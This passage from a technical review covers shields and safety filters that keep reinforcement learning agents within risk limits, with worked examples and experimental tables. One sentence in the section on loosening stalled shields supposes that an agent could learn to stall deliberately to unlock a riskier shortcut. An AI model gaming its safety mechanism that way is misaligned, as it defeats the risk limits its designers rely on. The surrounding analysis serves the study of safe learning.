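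Their examples also show what the method loses by counting only the worst path. With a limit of 0.05 on the violation probability, a policy with no risk earns 0.3, and a riskier one earns 0.9025 with a violation probability of 0.0975. Choosing between them with a fair coin earns about 0.60 with a violation probability of 0.049, which is within the limit. The method rejects this mixture because one of the two outcomes leads to a path with a cost of 0.1. A shield with a violation budget accepts it, since the agent can assign a budget of 0 to one action and 0.0975 to the other.

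### Getting more from the same data

Wide intervals are the biggest problem over long runs, where estimation errors can accumulate, and for actions missing from the data. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* gives each possible outcome of such an action an interval from almost 0 to 1. If a bad state is among the possible outcomes, the worst-case risk is close to 1 and the shield blocks the action. A shield built from an offline dataset may therefore block a safe action just because the old controller never used it. Brorholt and colleagues address this by updating the model while the agent learns.

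Knowing how the transition probabilities are related can make up for some missing data. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) assumes that the engineer knows a formula for each transition probability but not its parameter values. Suppose a Mars rover receives commands through two unreliable satellite channels. At one position it uses only the first channel, and the data put that channel's reliability between 0.8 and 0.9. At another it uses only the second, whose reliability the data put between 0.6 and 0.7. At a third position, which the rover has never visited, each command is equally likely to go through either channel. Estimating each position's interval separately would give no information about the third, but the formula averages the two channels' reliabilities and so puts its success probability between 0.7 and 0.8.

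The resulting sets are no longer rectangular, so Schnitzer and colleagues enlarge them into rectangular sets that are easier to solve and still contain the true model with the stated confidence. They compared these sets with ordinary intervals on the same 100,000 simulated runs at 99.9% confidence. The ordinary intervals already pooled data from transitions with identical formulas. The table shows the bounds on the rover's probability of success under the best policy for the true environment.

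| States in the rover model | Ordinary intervals | Shared parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 191,868 | 0 to 0.797 | 0.488 to 0.515 |
| 550,447 | 0 to 0.895 | 0.619 to 0.647 |
| 1,749,083 | 0 to 0.877 | 0.599 to 0.635 |

Ordinary intervals couldn't rule out that the best policy always fails. Shared parameters gave a useful lower bound and took only slightly longer to compute, about 2,306 seconds instead of 2,169 on the largest model. When the agent also used the learned model to decide where to collect more data, the tightest version reached the same guarantees with as few as a tenth of the runs.

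This gain depends on the formulas being correct. If they are wrong, the sets may exclude the true probabilities no matter how much data the engineer collects. The engineer can sometimes detect the mistake, because wrong formulas may leave no parameter values that fit all the intervals at once. At 99.9% confidence, correct formulas lead to such a conflict with probability at most 0.001, so an engineer who finds one has good reason to reject the formulas and return to ordinary intervals.

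## How is a learning agent kept within a shield, and what does that do to learning?

A sound shield's guarantee holds however badly the agent learns. But how the designer connects the shield to the agent affects what the agent learns and how fast. A learning algorithm uses records of the agent's actions and their results. When the shield replaces an action, the record contains both the action the agent proposed and the one the shield executed, and the algorithm has to credit the result to one of them.

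### Masking, replacement and projection

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022), a survey of methods that aim for zero risk, sorts the ways to connect a shield to a learning agent into three groups. With masking, the agent chooses only among allowed actions, as under a pre-shield. With replacement, a post-shield swaps a blocked action for an allowed one. Projection also replaces a blocked action after the agent proposes it, but always with the nearest allowed action. If a car's policy proposes a steering angle of 30 degrees and the shield permits at most 12, projection steers 12 degrees. This requires a measure of distance between actions, which may not exist for choices such as opening or closing a valve.

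A shield can replace a blocked action with a random allowed action or with the output of a fail-safe controller. Only the fail-safe controller is practical when there is no time to compute the whole set of allowed actions. Random replacement makes the agent explore more, because it spreads the probability of the blocked actions evenly over the allowed ones. A fail-safe controller concentrates that probability on one action, and projection concentrates it on the border of the allowed set. Krasowski and colleagues found that acting on the border often left very few allowed actions at the next step, and that small numerical errors sometimes left the projection problem without a solution.

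### Which action gets the credit

Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward from taking action a in state s, and moves it towards the observed result after each step. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO adjust the policy directly, raising the probability of actions that did better than expected. PPO is on-policy, meaning it assumes the actions in its data came from the current policy. A shield that overrules the agent can break this assumption.

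Suppose an agent can go forward, left or right, and each choice ends the run. Going left earns a reward of 5 and going right earns 8. If the agent proposes going forward, the shield blocks that action and always executes left instead. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four ways to learn from a blocked proposal.

| Rule (name in the survey) | Estimate for "forward" | Estimate for "left" |
|---|---|---|
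| Credit the proposal (naive) | moves towards 5 | unchanged |
| Credit the proposal, minus a penalty of 2 (adaption penalty) | moves towards 3 | unchanged |
| Credit the executed action (safe action) | unchanged | moves towards 5 |
| Credit the executed action and penalise the proposal (both) | moves towards 3 | moves towards 5 |

With Q-learning, the third rule never changes the estimate for "forward". This is harmless if the estimate started at 0, but designers sometimes start all estimates high to encourage exploration. If "forward" started at 10, the agent will keep preferring it and earning 5, even after it has learned that "right" is worth 8.

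With a policy gradient, the third rule penalizes the wrong action. Suppose the policy picks forward with probability 0.5, left with 0.2 and right with 0.3, so the average reward is 5.9. The network gives each action a score and converts the scores into probabilities. With the average reward as the baseline, crediting the proposed action changes the scores in proportion to −0.45 for forward, −0.18 for left and +0.63 for right. Crediting the executed action, as the third rule does, gives 0, −0.63 and +0.63. The whole penalty for the poor result then falls on left, and the agent is not discouraged from proposing forward again. In the survey's experiments, the third rule clearly harmed PPO, and Krasowski and colleagues recommend it only for off-policy methods, which can learn from actions that another policy chose.

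Penalising the agent for proposing blocked actions usually doesn't change the best policy. If the agent could have chosen the replacement action itself, it gains nothing from a blocked proposal even without a penalty. The exception is a fail-safe controller that can perform manoeuvres the agent can't. The agent can trigger these only by proposing a blocked action, so a penalty can discourage it from using the best manoeuvre available.

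Krasowski and colleagues compared the methods on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, with five learning algorithms and ten random seeds each. Every shielded run was safe. On the quadrotor, replacement earned more reward on average than projection or masking and intervened least. Replacement and projection both worked best with an added penalty, and these agents outperformed the unshielded ones. Without a penalty, projection did much worse than replacement. A likely reason is that projection gives every steering command above 12 degrees the same result, so the agent gets no signal that 25 is closer to acceptable than 30.

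Both tasks reward the agent for staying near a balanced position, which is also where it is safest, so the penalty and the reward encourage the same behavior. The masking method was a simple one for continuous actions, and it requires the set of allowed actions to be box-shaped. The ranking is therefore weak evidence about models with a short list of actions, where masking is easy.

Alshiekh and colleagues got a different result for penalties. In their experiments, the agent could submit a ranking of actions and update several estimates after one step. On a 15 × 9 grid with a moving opponent, the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalty found the optimal path, while agents that received penalties or submitted only one action at a time settled on worse paths.

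### Masking inside the algorithm

In Q-learning, the mask has to apply in two places. The agent chooses only among allowed actions, and the update must also look only at allowed actions in the next state:

Q(s, a) moves towards r + γ · max over allowed a′ of Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward and γ is the discount factor. If the maximum runs over all actions, the estimate for a blocked action that the agent has never tried can inflate the value of the state before it.

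For policy gradients, the usual method replaces the score of each blocked action with a large negative number before the network converts scores into probabilities. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives an example with four equally likely actions and a reward of 1 for the first. Without a mask, the gradient is 0.75 for the first action and −0.25 for each of the others. Masking the third action changes the gradient to 0.67, −0.33, 0 and −0.33. The paper proves that this is a correct policy gradient for the masked policy, because in each state the mask either leaves a score alone or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, which is all the standard policy gradient theorem requires.

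The learning update must use the same masked probabilities that the agent used to choose its action. Huang and Ontañón also tested an agent that sampled actions with the mask but computed its updates without it. On the largest map of a small strategy game, this agent needed 49% of the training time to solve the task, while the correctly masked agent needed 18%.

They also compared masking with penalties for invalid moves. The agent had to select one of its units and send it to harvest resources. On a 24 × 24 map, usually only 2 of the 576 positions held a unit it could select. With masking, the agent earned the full reward of 40 on all four map sizes. With penalties, it did so only on the smallest map with the smallest penalty, and its average reward on the three larger maps was never above 1. The game ignored invalid moves, but an agent that learned about dangerous moves in the same way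 would have an accident each time it tried one.

Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, explain why learning without a mask goes wrong. Consider an agent that must walk down a corridor to a staircase. In the corridor, "descend" does nothing useful, so each update lowers its score. The network uses the same parameters for every state, so the score also falls at the staircase, which the agent has not yet reached. For a simplified network, they prove that the probability of choosing "descend" on arrival is at most

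e^(−K) / n

where n is the number of actions and K adds up the suppression from all earlier updates. With n = 10 and K = 5, the agent would descend less than once in 1,400 visits.

Masking prevents this by giving blocked actions no gradient. With a post-shield that penalises the agent for proposing blocked actions, a penalty for entering a crossing in heavy traffic could also make the agent reluctant to enter an empty one. The theorem assumes that the network represents the two situations similarly, so it does not apply to Q-learning with a table, where each state has its own estimates. It therefore cannot explain the poor paths in the grid experiment of Alshiekh and colleagues.

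### When convergence results survive

Some learning algorithms, such as Q-learning with a table, provably converge to the best policy in any finite MDP if they try every action often enough and shrink their updates at a suitable rate. Alshiekh and colleagues extend such results to shielded learning by treating the shield as part of the environment. The shield and the original MDP together form a new MDP, so an algorithm that converges on every MDP also converges on this one.

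The argument has two conditions. First, the shield must behave the same way throughout training. It may choose replacements at random, but the probabilities must not change over time. Second, the agent must see the shield's internal state if it affects the shield's decisions. In the water-tank example, the shield lets the agent close the valve only if it has been open for three seconds. An agent that sees the water level but not the timer would find that the same choice at the same level sometimes closes the valve and sometimes doesn't. A shield that depends only on the current state, such as a δ-shield, automatically meets the second condition.

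Shields that change while the agent learns, including the online shield of Heck and colleagues, fail the first condition as long as they keep changing. Deep reinforcement learning often has no convergence guarantee even without a shield.

When learning converges, the agent has the best policy under the shield, which may be worse than the best safe policy. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, identify a case where the two are equally good. They study safety filters, the counterpart of shields in control engineering, and call a filter perfect if it makes every action safe and never changes an action that was already safe. Under a perfect filter, a policy whose reward is within ε of the best possible is also within ε of the best safe policy, provided the same filter stays on after training.

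The proof works because the filter makes any policy safe and leaves safe policies unchanged, so the filtered policies are exactly the safe ones. Rewards are credited to the action the agent proposed, with no penalty when the filter replaces it, and the agent needs no information about the filter. The theorem also assumes that rewards are bounded, that the environment and the filter don't change, and that each run starts in a state from which safety is possible.

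Safety here means zero risk, the only threshold at which a shield can be both sound and fully permissive. A θ-shield or δ-shield with a looser limit may exclude the best safe policy or admit unsafe ones. Oh and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between safety and performance "is not inherent", but they compare against the best policy that never fails. A policy that takes some risk can earn more reward, as in the drone experiment where the zero-risk shield forced a long detour.

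In their experiments, a simulated car had to reach a goal among pillars or drive fast around a circle inside a wall. A filter that simulated a fallback manoeuvre before approving each action allowed no violations in either task over five random seeds. A second filter, which relied on a neural network's estimate of safety, allowed some violations, but fewer than the unfiltered methods. On the circle task, the agent with the first filter learned much faster than the others and ended with a higher reward. The fastest path runs close to the wall, and an unfiltered run ended whenever the car crossed the wall, so the filter kept the agent on the part of the task that earned reward.

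### Pac-Man and the warehouse

The 2020 experiments by Jansen and colleagues were among the first to combine learning with a shield that accepts some risk. In Pac-Man, the agent gained 10 points for each dot and lost 1 for each step. The round ended when the agent cleared the maze, gaining 500 points, or was caught, losing 500. The table shows averages over 300 training rounds.

| Maze size | Ghosts | Score without / with shield | Win rate without / with shield |
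|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | −359.6 / 535.3 | 0.04 / 0.84 |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | −195.6 / 253.9 | 0.04 / 0.40 |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | −220.8 / −40.5 | 0.01 / 0.07 |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | −129.3 / 339.9 | 0.00 / 0.00 |

In the largest maze, the shielded agent scored far more than the unshielded one but still lost every round. Since each loss deducted 500 points, its average score of 340 means it collected at least 84 dots per round, compared with at least 37 for the unshielded agent. With its ten-step horizon, the shield delayed capture but did not keep the agent from being surrounded.

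In the warehouse, the average score rose from −186 without a shield to −27.6 with two shielded crossings and 420 with eight. The agent lost 500 points for a collision and earned 500 for delivering every package, so most of the improvement probably came from fewer runs ending in a collision.

The unshielded agents were weak baselines. The Pac-Man agent used Q-learning with only three features: the distance to the nearest dot, whether a collision was imminent, and whether a ghost was one step away. It could not have learned to plan around a ghost five steps away, however long it trained. The shield had a model of the ghosts' behaviour and a ten-step lookahead. Much of the difference in the table therefore comes from the shield's extra information, and an agent with more information about the maze might have gained less from shielding.

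### When the shield hides a better policy

A masked agent never receives the reward of a blocked action. If the best route includes such an action, the learning curve levels off just as it would at the true optimum, and nothing in the agent's data shows that a better policy exists. Jansen and colleagues note that a small risk now can sometimes reduce the danger later, so a shield with a short horizon may block the safer course. For example, it might make a forklift wait at a quiet crossing until other forklifts arrive, when crossing earlier would have been safer.

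The proposed remedy, temporarily lowering δ when progress stalls, doesn't help if waiting is perfectly safe, because every positive δ then blocks all risky actions. The forklift stays where it is until δ reaches 0, which switches the shield off completely. An additive or fixed limit would let the designer loosen the shield gradually.

Loosening the shield when the agent stalls also doesn't limit the total risk. If an agent stalls 20 times in a run, and each time the looser shield lets it take one action with a 2% chance of an accident, the probability of an accident during the run is about 0.33. A learning agent might learn to stall deliberately so that the shield allows a shortcut with a higher reward. Because the shield now changes over time, the convergence argument also fails unless the agent can observe the current δ and whatever the shield uses to measure progress. A designer who has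 promised a limit on total risk would have to count the risk added by every loosening toward that limit.

Jansen and colleagues also suggest writing the goal into the specification. With a deadline for reaching the exit, for example, the shield would stop the forklift from waiting too long. The drawback is that the designer must then define and model the agent's goal for the shield.

### Agents that cannot see their exact state

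*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2023) combines shields with deep reinforcement learning for agents that receive only partial information about their state. The shield tracks the belief support, the set of states the agent might be in. After each action and observation, it collects every state the action could have led to and discards those that don't fit the observation. Like the classical shield, the method needs only a list of possible transitions.

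The shield allows an action only if, whatever the agent observes next, some policy can still avoid all bad states with certainty and eventually reach the goal. Each action must be safe in every state the agent might be in. Suppose a robot can't tell which of two cells it is in. Only going left is safe in the first, and only going right is safe in the second. Neither move is sure to be safe, so the shield must keep the robot out of this position or make it use a sensor first.

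A shield that keeps the agent out of bad states still works if its list of transitions includes some that never happen; the extra transitions only make it stricter. A shield for reaching a goal needs an exact list, because it might otherwise allow actions that depend on a path that doesn't exist. Even with an exact list, the shield guarantees that the agent will eventually reach the goal only if the agent keeps trying every allowed action, and it sets no limit on how long that takes.

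The tests used six grid worlds and five learning methods, including PPO, two forms of deep Q-learning and REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method. Most of the detailed results are for REINFORCE. The shield usually made learning much faster. In a grid with obstacles, an unshielded agent moving at random crashed after about 12 steps. With the shield, it reached the goal after about 47 steps, so it received the reward for success from the start of training. In another grid, the unshielded agent learned to stay in a corner where nothing could catch it, which earned a reward of −100 out of a possible 991.

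Without a shield, giving the network the belief support as an extra input also helped, but less, and the agent still had accidents. In a grid called Evade, the shield made little difference to the reward. It blocked few actions, and those it blocked rarely led to a collision. A random agent reached the goal there in about 1% of runs without the shield and 8% with it, so rewards were scarce either way.

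### Taking the shield away

Carr and colleagues also switched the shield off after 1,000 of the 5,000 training episodes, either at once or by gradually lowering the probability of applying it to zero. The table shows the number of episodes with a violation, averaged over the six grids.

| Setting | During training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield always on | 0 | 0 |
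| Shield switched off at once | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield faded out | 27 | 5 |

The agent whose shield was removed abruptly had relied on it. Its first 1,000 episodes were safe, so all 1,867 violations occurred in the remaining 4,000, a rate of 47%. It had learned how to reach the goal but not which actions to avoid. Even so, after training it had about half as many violations as the agent that never had a shield.

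A masked action gets no gradient, so its score depends only on how the network generalises from other states. Once the mask is removed, that score affects which action the agent chooses. Fading the shield lets the agent occasionally experience what the shield was preventing, while most episodes still succeed. There were few violations during training partly because the shield was still helping, so the five violations after training are better evidence that the agent had learned to avoid danger.

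The abstract describes agents trained this way as remaining safe once the shield is gone, which is too strong a claim even for the faded shield. Five violations may be acceptable if an accident is only a nuisance, the case Carr and colleagues have in mind when they discuss overly cautious shields. But the figures are averages over six small grids, with one learning method, and no theorem covers the agent once the shield is gone.

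Huang and Ontañón found the same dependence on masks in their strategy game. Without the mask, the average reward of trained agents fell from 40 to 33.5 on the smallest map and to 17.4 on the largest. On the largest map, the agents tried to select a unit that wasn't there about 150 times per game, out of at most 200 actions.

Penalising blocked proposals encourages the agent to learn the shield's rules, but Alshiekh and colleagues point out that the final policy can still include unsafe actions. This is likely without a penalty, because the agent gets the replacement action's reward when it proposes an unsafe one. In the example with three directions, if going right earned only 4, an agent credited for its proposals would value both forward and left at 5, so it would have no reason to prefer left. Their shields therefore stay on after training, with or without the penalty.

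Zabounidis and colleagues train the network to predict which actions the mask would allow, and use this prediction in place of the mask after training. They count an action as invalid if it is useless or if it is catastrophic, such as walking into lava. In their tests on video games, using the predicted mask lowered the score only from 43.9 to 43.2. But an average performance score can stay high despite a rare fatal mistake. The network can also predict the mask incorrectly, so an agent that relies on the prediction loses the shield's guarantee.

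## Can the model, the shield and the policy be learned together?

A shield built from data needs observations of the actions it allows or blocks, including the dangerous ones. If no simulator or existing dataset supplies them, the agent has to collect them by acting, which it shouldn't do without a shield. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid this problem by sampling every state-action pair in a simulator before training starts. In many applications, though, the only way to sample an action is to take it in the real system.

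An agent needs some prior knowledge to learn what is dangerous without failing. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) notes that an agent must fail a few times during training if its only information about danger is a signal that a failure has occurred.

*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) analyses the problem for deterministic systems. The agent starts with a rough model that gives a set of possible next states for each state and action. It computes the largest zone of state-action pairs in which it can stay safe forever, whichever of those next states occur. It then explores the zone, uses the observations to shrink the sets, and computes a new zone. The zone never gets smaller, and in a finite system the process ends after finitely many rounds. But the final zone may be smaller than the one the agent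 could safely use if it knew the system exactly.

The zone can grow only if data from inside it rule out some transitions outside it. Yang, Zheng and Li therefore assume continuity, meaning that similar actions in similar states have similar results. Suppose a change of size d in the state and action moves the next state by at most 2d, and the agent has tested an action 0.1 away from an untested one. The two results are then at most 0.2 apart. If every state within 0.2 of the tested result is in the zone, the agent can add the untested action without trying it first.

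An ordinary interval MDP keeps separate counts for each state-action pair, so trying one action does not narrow the intervals for another. Once a shield blocks an action, the intervals for that action stop narrowing. The action's computed risk can still fall if the states it leads to prove safer than estimated.

### Recomputing a shield while the system runs

In *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty*, Pranger, Bloem and colleagues (2020) update a shield at regular intervals to keep up with a changing environment. Their shields can overrule traffic-light controllers. The state of a junction is the number of cars waiting on each of four roads, together with the controller's next command. The shield's model at first caps each queue at three cars, and the method raises the caps when longer queues appear. Every 500 seconds, the method re-estimates the transition probabilities and computes a new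 shield.

To follow changes in traffic, the method gives old data less weight. Each time it observes an action, it multiplies that action's old counts by a factor below 1 and adds 1 for the outcome that occurred. With the factor of 0.3 used in the main experiment, the latest outcome soon accounts for 70% of the estimate. This would be a poor way to estimate the risk of rare accidents, because the estimated probability would jump to about 0.7 after an accident, then fall below 0.002 after five tries without another.

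In one simulation, the controller changed the lights every 20 seconds regardless of traffic. After 500 seconds, the share of cars arriving on one road rose to 65%. The shields cut total waiting time by orders of magnitude. They had a similar effect at six junctions in a simulation of Helsinki, where a blocked highway sent cars onto smaller roads. Neither experiment included a shield that never updated, so some of the improvement may come from reacting to queues. However, updating seems to have mattered, because shields with a higher penalty for overruling the controller improved waiting times only after several updates had raised the caps.

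The computation was fast because the model describes the controller's commands with probabilities. With a cap of nine cars per road, it took 0.16 seconds, compared with 632 seconds for an earlier method that treats the controller as an opponent. But the shield now depends on how the controller behaves, whereas a sound shield works for any policy. Pranger and colleagues also minimise an average penalty for unequal queues and for overruling the controller, and they don't limit the probability of a violation.

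In *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, Waga and colleagues (2022) learn a shield during training, without a predetermined model, by inferring an automaton from the agent's experience and building the shield from it. In their experiments, this prevented undesired exploration and often improved the final controller. The method assumes that the actions of the controller and the environment together determine the next state, so it can't represent a floor on which the agent slips one time in ten.

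### A single loop for all three

Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues combine the estimation of probabilities, the computation of a shield and Q-learning in one loop. The engineer supplies the list of possible transitions but not their probabilities. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Start with an empty Q-table and a count of zero for every transition.
2. Before the first episode and after every u episodes, re-estimate the model from all counts so far and compute a new θ-shield from it.
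3. At each step, with probability ε, pick an action at random from all available actions. Otherwise, take the action with the highest Q-value among those the shield allows.
4. Observe the reward and the next state, update the Q-value and add 1 to the count for that transition.
5. After the last episode, return the policy, the shield and the estimated model.

By default, the shield's limit is θ = 0.05 over the next 100 steps, and its fallback allows actions within κ = 0.01 of the safest. The algorithm uses linearly updated intervals, updates the shield every 1,000 episodes and sets ε to 0.05.

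The algorithm changes the shield only between episodes, so it avoids the coin-flip problem that Heck and colleagues found with updates during a run. But keeping the shield fixed during an episode protects the agent only if that shield is sound, and a θ-shield doesn't limit the total risk of a run.

### Cautious and optimistic shields

Once the algorithm has probability intervals, it can compute each action's risk from the worst or the best probabilities in them. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues call the first kind of shield robust and the second optimistic. The robust shield is more cautious, but it can't distinguish an action known to be dangerous from one the agent has hardly tried.

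Suppose an agent can take route A, which has a true accident risk of 0.06, or route B, which is safe. It has taken A 1,000 times with 60 accidents and has never taken B. With a prior interval from almost 0 to almost 1 and a strength of 10, the interval for A's risk is now about 0.059 to 0.069, while B's is unchanged.

Under the robust shield, neither route meets the risk limit of 0.05, so the shield falls back to allowing only A, which has the lower worst-case risk. The agent then collects more data about A, which makes A look even better than B. The agent can keep having accidents on 6% of its runs while the shield blocks B, which is safe.

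The optimistic shield allows only B, because B's risk could be close to 0 while the lower bound on A's risk already exceeds the limit. If B is safe, the agent learns this quickly. But if B's true risk is 0.5, the agent has about 500 accidents before the shield's next update 1,000 episodes later.

### Exploring outside the shield

Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues found that robust shields prevented exploration in practice, so the random steps in their algorithm ignore the shield. In the two-route example, these steps take the agent down route B in 2.5% of episodes. With the default limits, the robust shield would first allow B after about 6,000 episodes. If B required three blocked moves in a row, each with the same 2.5% chance, the agent would complete the route only once in 64,000 episodes.

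They also tested a version that explored only within the shield. In some environments, this made no significant difference to the reward, because the first route the agent found was good enough. In two others, the agent missed better routes.

When the agent explores outside the shield, no theorem limits the risk during training. With ε = 0.05, about 64% of 20-step episodes include at least one random step. A random step may be one the shield allows, but nothing prevents it from being fatal. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues state that violations may not be entirely avoidable and aim to keep their number low, so safety during training is measured experimentally.

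Removing the random steps wouldn't provide a guarantee either. The default intervals have no confidence level. The alternative intervals, based on Hoeffding's inequality, have a nominal confidence level of 90%, but the algorithm recomputes them after every batch of episodes without a confidence sequence.

### Experiments in five environments

The experiments covered 21 configurations, with each run repeated 100 times. For comparison, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues trained an unshielded agent penalized for violations and an agent whose shield used the true transition probabilities. They calculated the risk of the final policies with the model checker PRISM, so these figures don't depend on observing rare accidents.

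| Environment | States | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 1,665 | Keep a safe vertical distance from a plane that changes altitude at random |
| Antlion | 400 | Get around a predator, with a higher chance of slipping towards it at close range |
| Sinkholes | 400 | Reach one of several goals without falling into a hole |
| Crossroads | 202 | Choose between a safe road and a more rewarding, dangerous one, then follow it for 100 steps |
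| Gravity | 2,000 | Visit checkpoints near a gravity well without crashing into it |

In most environments, the agent with the adaptive shield had about as many violations during training as the agent whose shield used the true probabilities. The unshielded agent was generally less safe. In the gravity environment, its final policy crashed in 99.2% of episodes, compared with about 4% for the policy learned with the default adaptive shield.

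Despite a strong penalty for violations, the unshielded agent in the crossroads environment chose the dangerous road, which leads to a violation 40.1% of the time. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues attribute this to the more frequent positive rewards. Discounting probably contributed too, because with the discount factor of 0.9 used in training, a penalty 75 steps away has about 1/2,700 of the weight of an immediate one.

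The aircraft environment gave the opposite result. With the default robust shield, the final policy had a violation probability of 8.3%, slightly worse than the unshielded agent's 7.3%. The agent had found an imperfect route early, and frequent visits made that route look safer than the alternatives. The shield then kept the agent on it, as in the example with routes A and B. Learning how the other plane moves took more data than learning about fixed obstacles, so the shield mostly used its fallback, which also explains how the risk could exceed the limit θ = 0.05.

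In the antlion environment, the agent hardly left the area around its starting position when its shield was based on point estimates. The prior for these estimates gives all possible outcomes of an untried action equal probability, so a slip towards the predator is initially rated as likely as a successful move. The robust shields let the agent reach the goal, but only along a few narrow paths. The unshielded agent and the one whose shield used the true probabilities explored more widely around their routes.

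### How often to update

More frequent updates bring new data into the shield sooner, but they didn't reliably make the final policy better or safer. The table shows the final policy's reward and violation probability for different update intervals. The crossroads results were the same for every interval.

| Environment | Every 250 episodes | Every 500 | Every 1,000 | Every 1,500 | Every 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
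| Aircraft | 14.94 / 12.9% | 14.99 / 10.5% | 14.89 / 8.3% | 14.81 / 7.8% | 14.72 / 7.0% |
| Antlion | −10.74 / 9.7% | −10.46 / 11.0% | 5.27 / 4.5% | 6.17 / 3.7% | 6.06 / 4.0% |
| Sinkholes | 78.71 / 5.4% | 84.78 / 4.1% | 57.05 / 3.6% | 54.40 / 3.6% | 57.93 / 3.6% |
| Gravity | −2.32 / 0.0% | 2.95 / 1.9% | 8.27 / 3.9% | 11.02 / 3.5% | 12.92 / 8.2% |

In the aircraft environment, waiting 2,000 episodes instead of 250 before the first update lowered the violation probability from 12.9% to 7.0%. The fallback rule is a likely explanation. Before the first update, the robust shield classifies nearly every action as unsafe. If all actions have a worst-case risk close to 1, they are all within κ of the safest, so the fallback allows them all. The shield may therefore block almost nothing at first, when it is meant to be strictest. An early update ends this free exploration before the agent has seen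 many routes.

The sinkholes environment doesn't fit this pattern. The agent earned its highest reward, 84.78, with updates every 500 episodes, and much less with longer intervals. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues conclude that no single interval is best for all environments.

Updates also disrupt the agent's learning. In the antlion, sinkholes and gravity environments, the reward fell after the first update, because a new shield changes the results of the agent's choices. The reward recovered as the agent adapted.

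### How far ahead to look

The horizon had little effect in the antlion and sinkholes environments, and aircraft episodes end after 20 steps anyway. In the other two environments, it largely determined how safe the final policy was.

| Horizon in steps | Crossroads: reward / violation probability | Gravity: reward / violation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.57 / 40.1% | 24.61 / 47.1% |
| 25 | 9.57 / 40.1% | 22.16 / 21.5% |
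| 50 | 9.57 / 40.1% | 19.36 / 13.2% |
| 75 | 9.57 / 40.1% | 13.55 / 6.9% |
| 100 | 5.12 / 0.0% | 8.27 / 4.0% |
| 150 | 5.12 / 0.0% | 3.81 / 2.5% |
| 200 | 5.12 / 0.0% | 1.24 / 1.5% |

At the crossroads, the shield made the agent no safer at any tested horizon up to 75 steps, but removed the risk completely at every tested horizon of 100 steps or more. With a 75-step horizon and a limit of 0.05, the shield did not block the dangerous road, so most of the road's 40.1% risk must arise after those 75 steps. By the time that risk comes within the horizon, the agent is committed to the road and no better action is available. A designer who tested only horizons of 6, 12, 25, 50 and 75 steps would see no improvement and might wrongly conclude that looking further ahead does not help.

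The 0.0% applies only to the final policy. During training, the random steps still sometimes send the agent down the dangerous road. If the two roads are the only choices at the start, the agent takes the dangerous one in 2.5% of episodes. This causes a violation in about 1% of all episodes, or roughly 100 in 10,000.

In the gravity environment, there is no such sudden change. Extending the horizon from 6 to 200 steps lowered the violation probability from 47.1% to 1.5%, but it reduced the reward from 24.61 to 1.24. Much of the lost reward comes from uncertainty about the probabilities. With the true probabilities, the shield achieved a reward of 19.86 at a violation probability of 4.5%. The adaptive shield with a 100-step horizon had a similar risk but a reward of only 8.27. A robust shield assumes the worst probabilities at every step, so a longer horizon makes it more pessimistic.

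### Starting from a known safe policy

A guarantee that covers training is possible if the engineer already has a policy that is safer than required. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, limit the expected cost of each episode. As in other constrained MDPs, this expected cost can be the violation probability, with p as the limit. "Zero constraint violation" then means that, with a chosen confidence level, every policy used during training has a violation probability of at most p, so accidents can still happen.

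The algorithm first repeats the known safe policy to collect data, until a pessimistic estimate of that policy's risk falls below the midpoint between its true risk and p. From then on, it considers every policy whose pessimistic risk estimate is at most p and picks the one with the highest optimistic reward estimate. The policies it considers include some that try an unfamiliar action with a small probability, so the agent can gather data about any action without exceeding the limit, whereas a robust θ-shield would block an untested action outright.

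The three-stage chain shows how slow this can be. With p = 0.2 and a careful policy whose risk is 0.1, the midpoint between them is 0.15. For 100 million planned episodes and 95% confidence, the published formula means the agent must follow the careful policy for about 27 million episodes before it may try anything else. It could then take the risky action at stage 1 in only about one episode in 1,700. The formula's safety margin grows with the number of states and steps, and it applies even to actions with only one possible outcome.

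The loss of reward also depends on how much safer the known policy is than required. Liu and colleagues prove that the total loss compared with the best safe policy grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes. The main term of their bound is inversely proportional to the gap between p and the known policy's risk.

If the engineer knows that a sufficiently safe policy exists but not what it is, the second algorithm provides a weaker guarantee. With high probability, the total excess risk over all episodes stays below a constant, however long training lasts. But safe episodes can offset dangerous ones in this total, so the risk in some early episodes can be far above p.

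## What can make a shield's guarantee fail in use?

Proofs about shields assume that the real environment behaves like the model, or like one of the models in an interval MDP. Heck and colleagues therefore say that a shield enforces safety "within the assumed model". A confidence level covers only errors from an unlucky sample, not those from an environment that has changed since the engineer collected the data or a sensor that reports the wrong state. More data of the same kind doesn't correct these other errors and can make them worse.

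### When the environment changes

Brorholt and colleagues, whose algorithm learns the model, the shield and the policy together, assume that the unknown probabilities stay the same. Suppose an engineer estimates the hazards in the three-stage chain when each is 0.1, and wear later raises them all to 0.15. With 77,000 samples per hazard and p = 0.2, the shield lets an agent that was careful at stage 1 take the risky action at stage 2. After the change, this policy has a violation probability of 0.28. With only 1,000 samples per hazard, the intervals are wider, so the shield lets the agent take that action with a probability of at most 0.40, and the violation probability after the change is about 0.20. The larger dataset gives a higher violation probability here because it narrows the intervals around the old hazard value.

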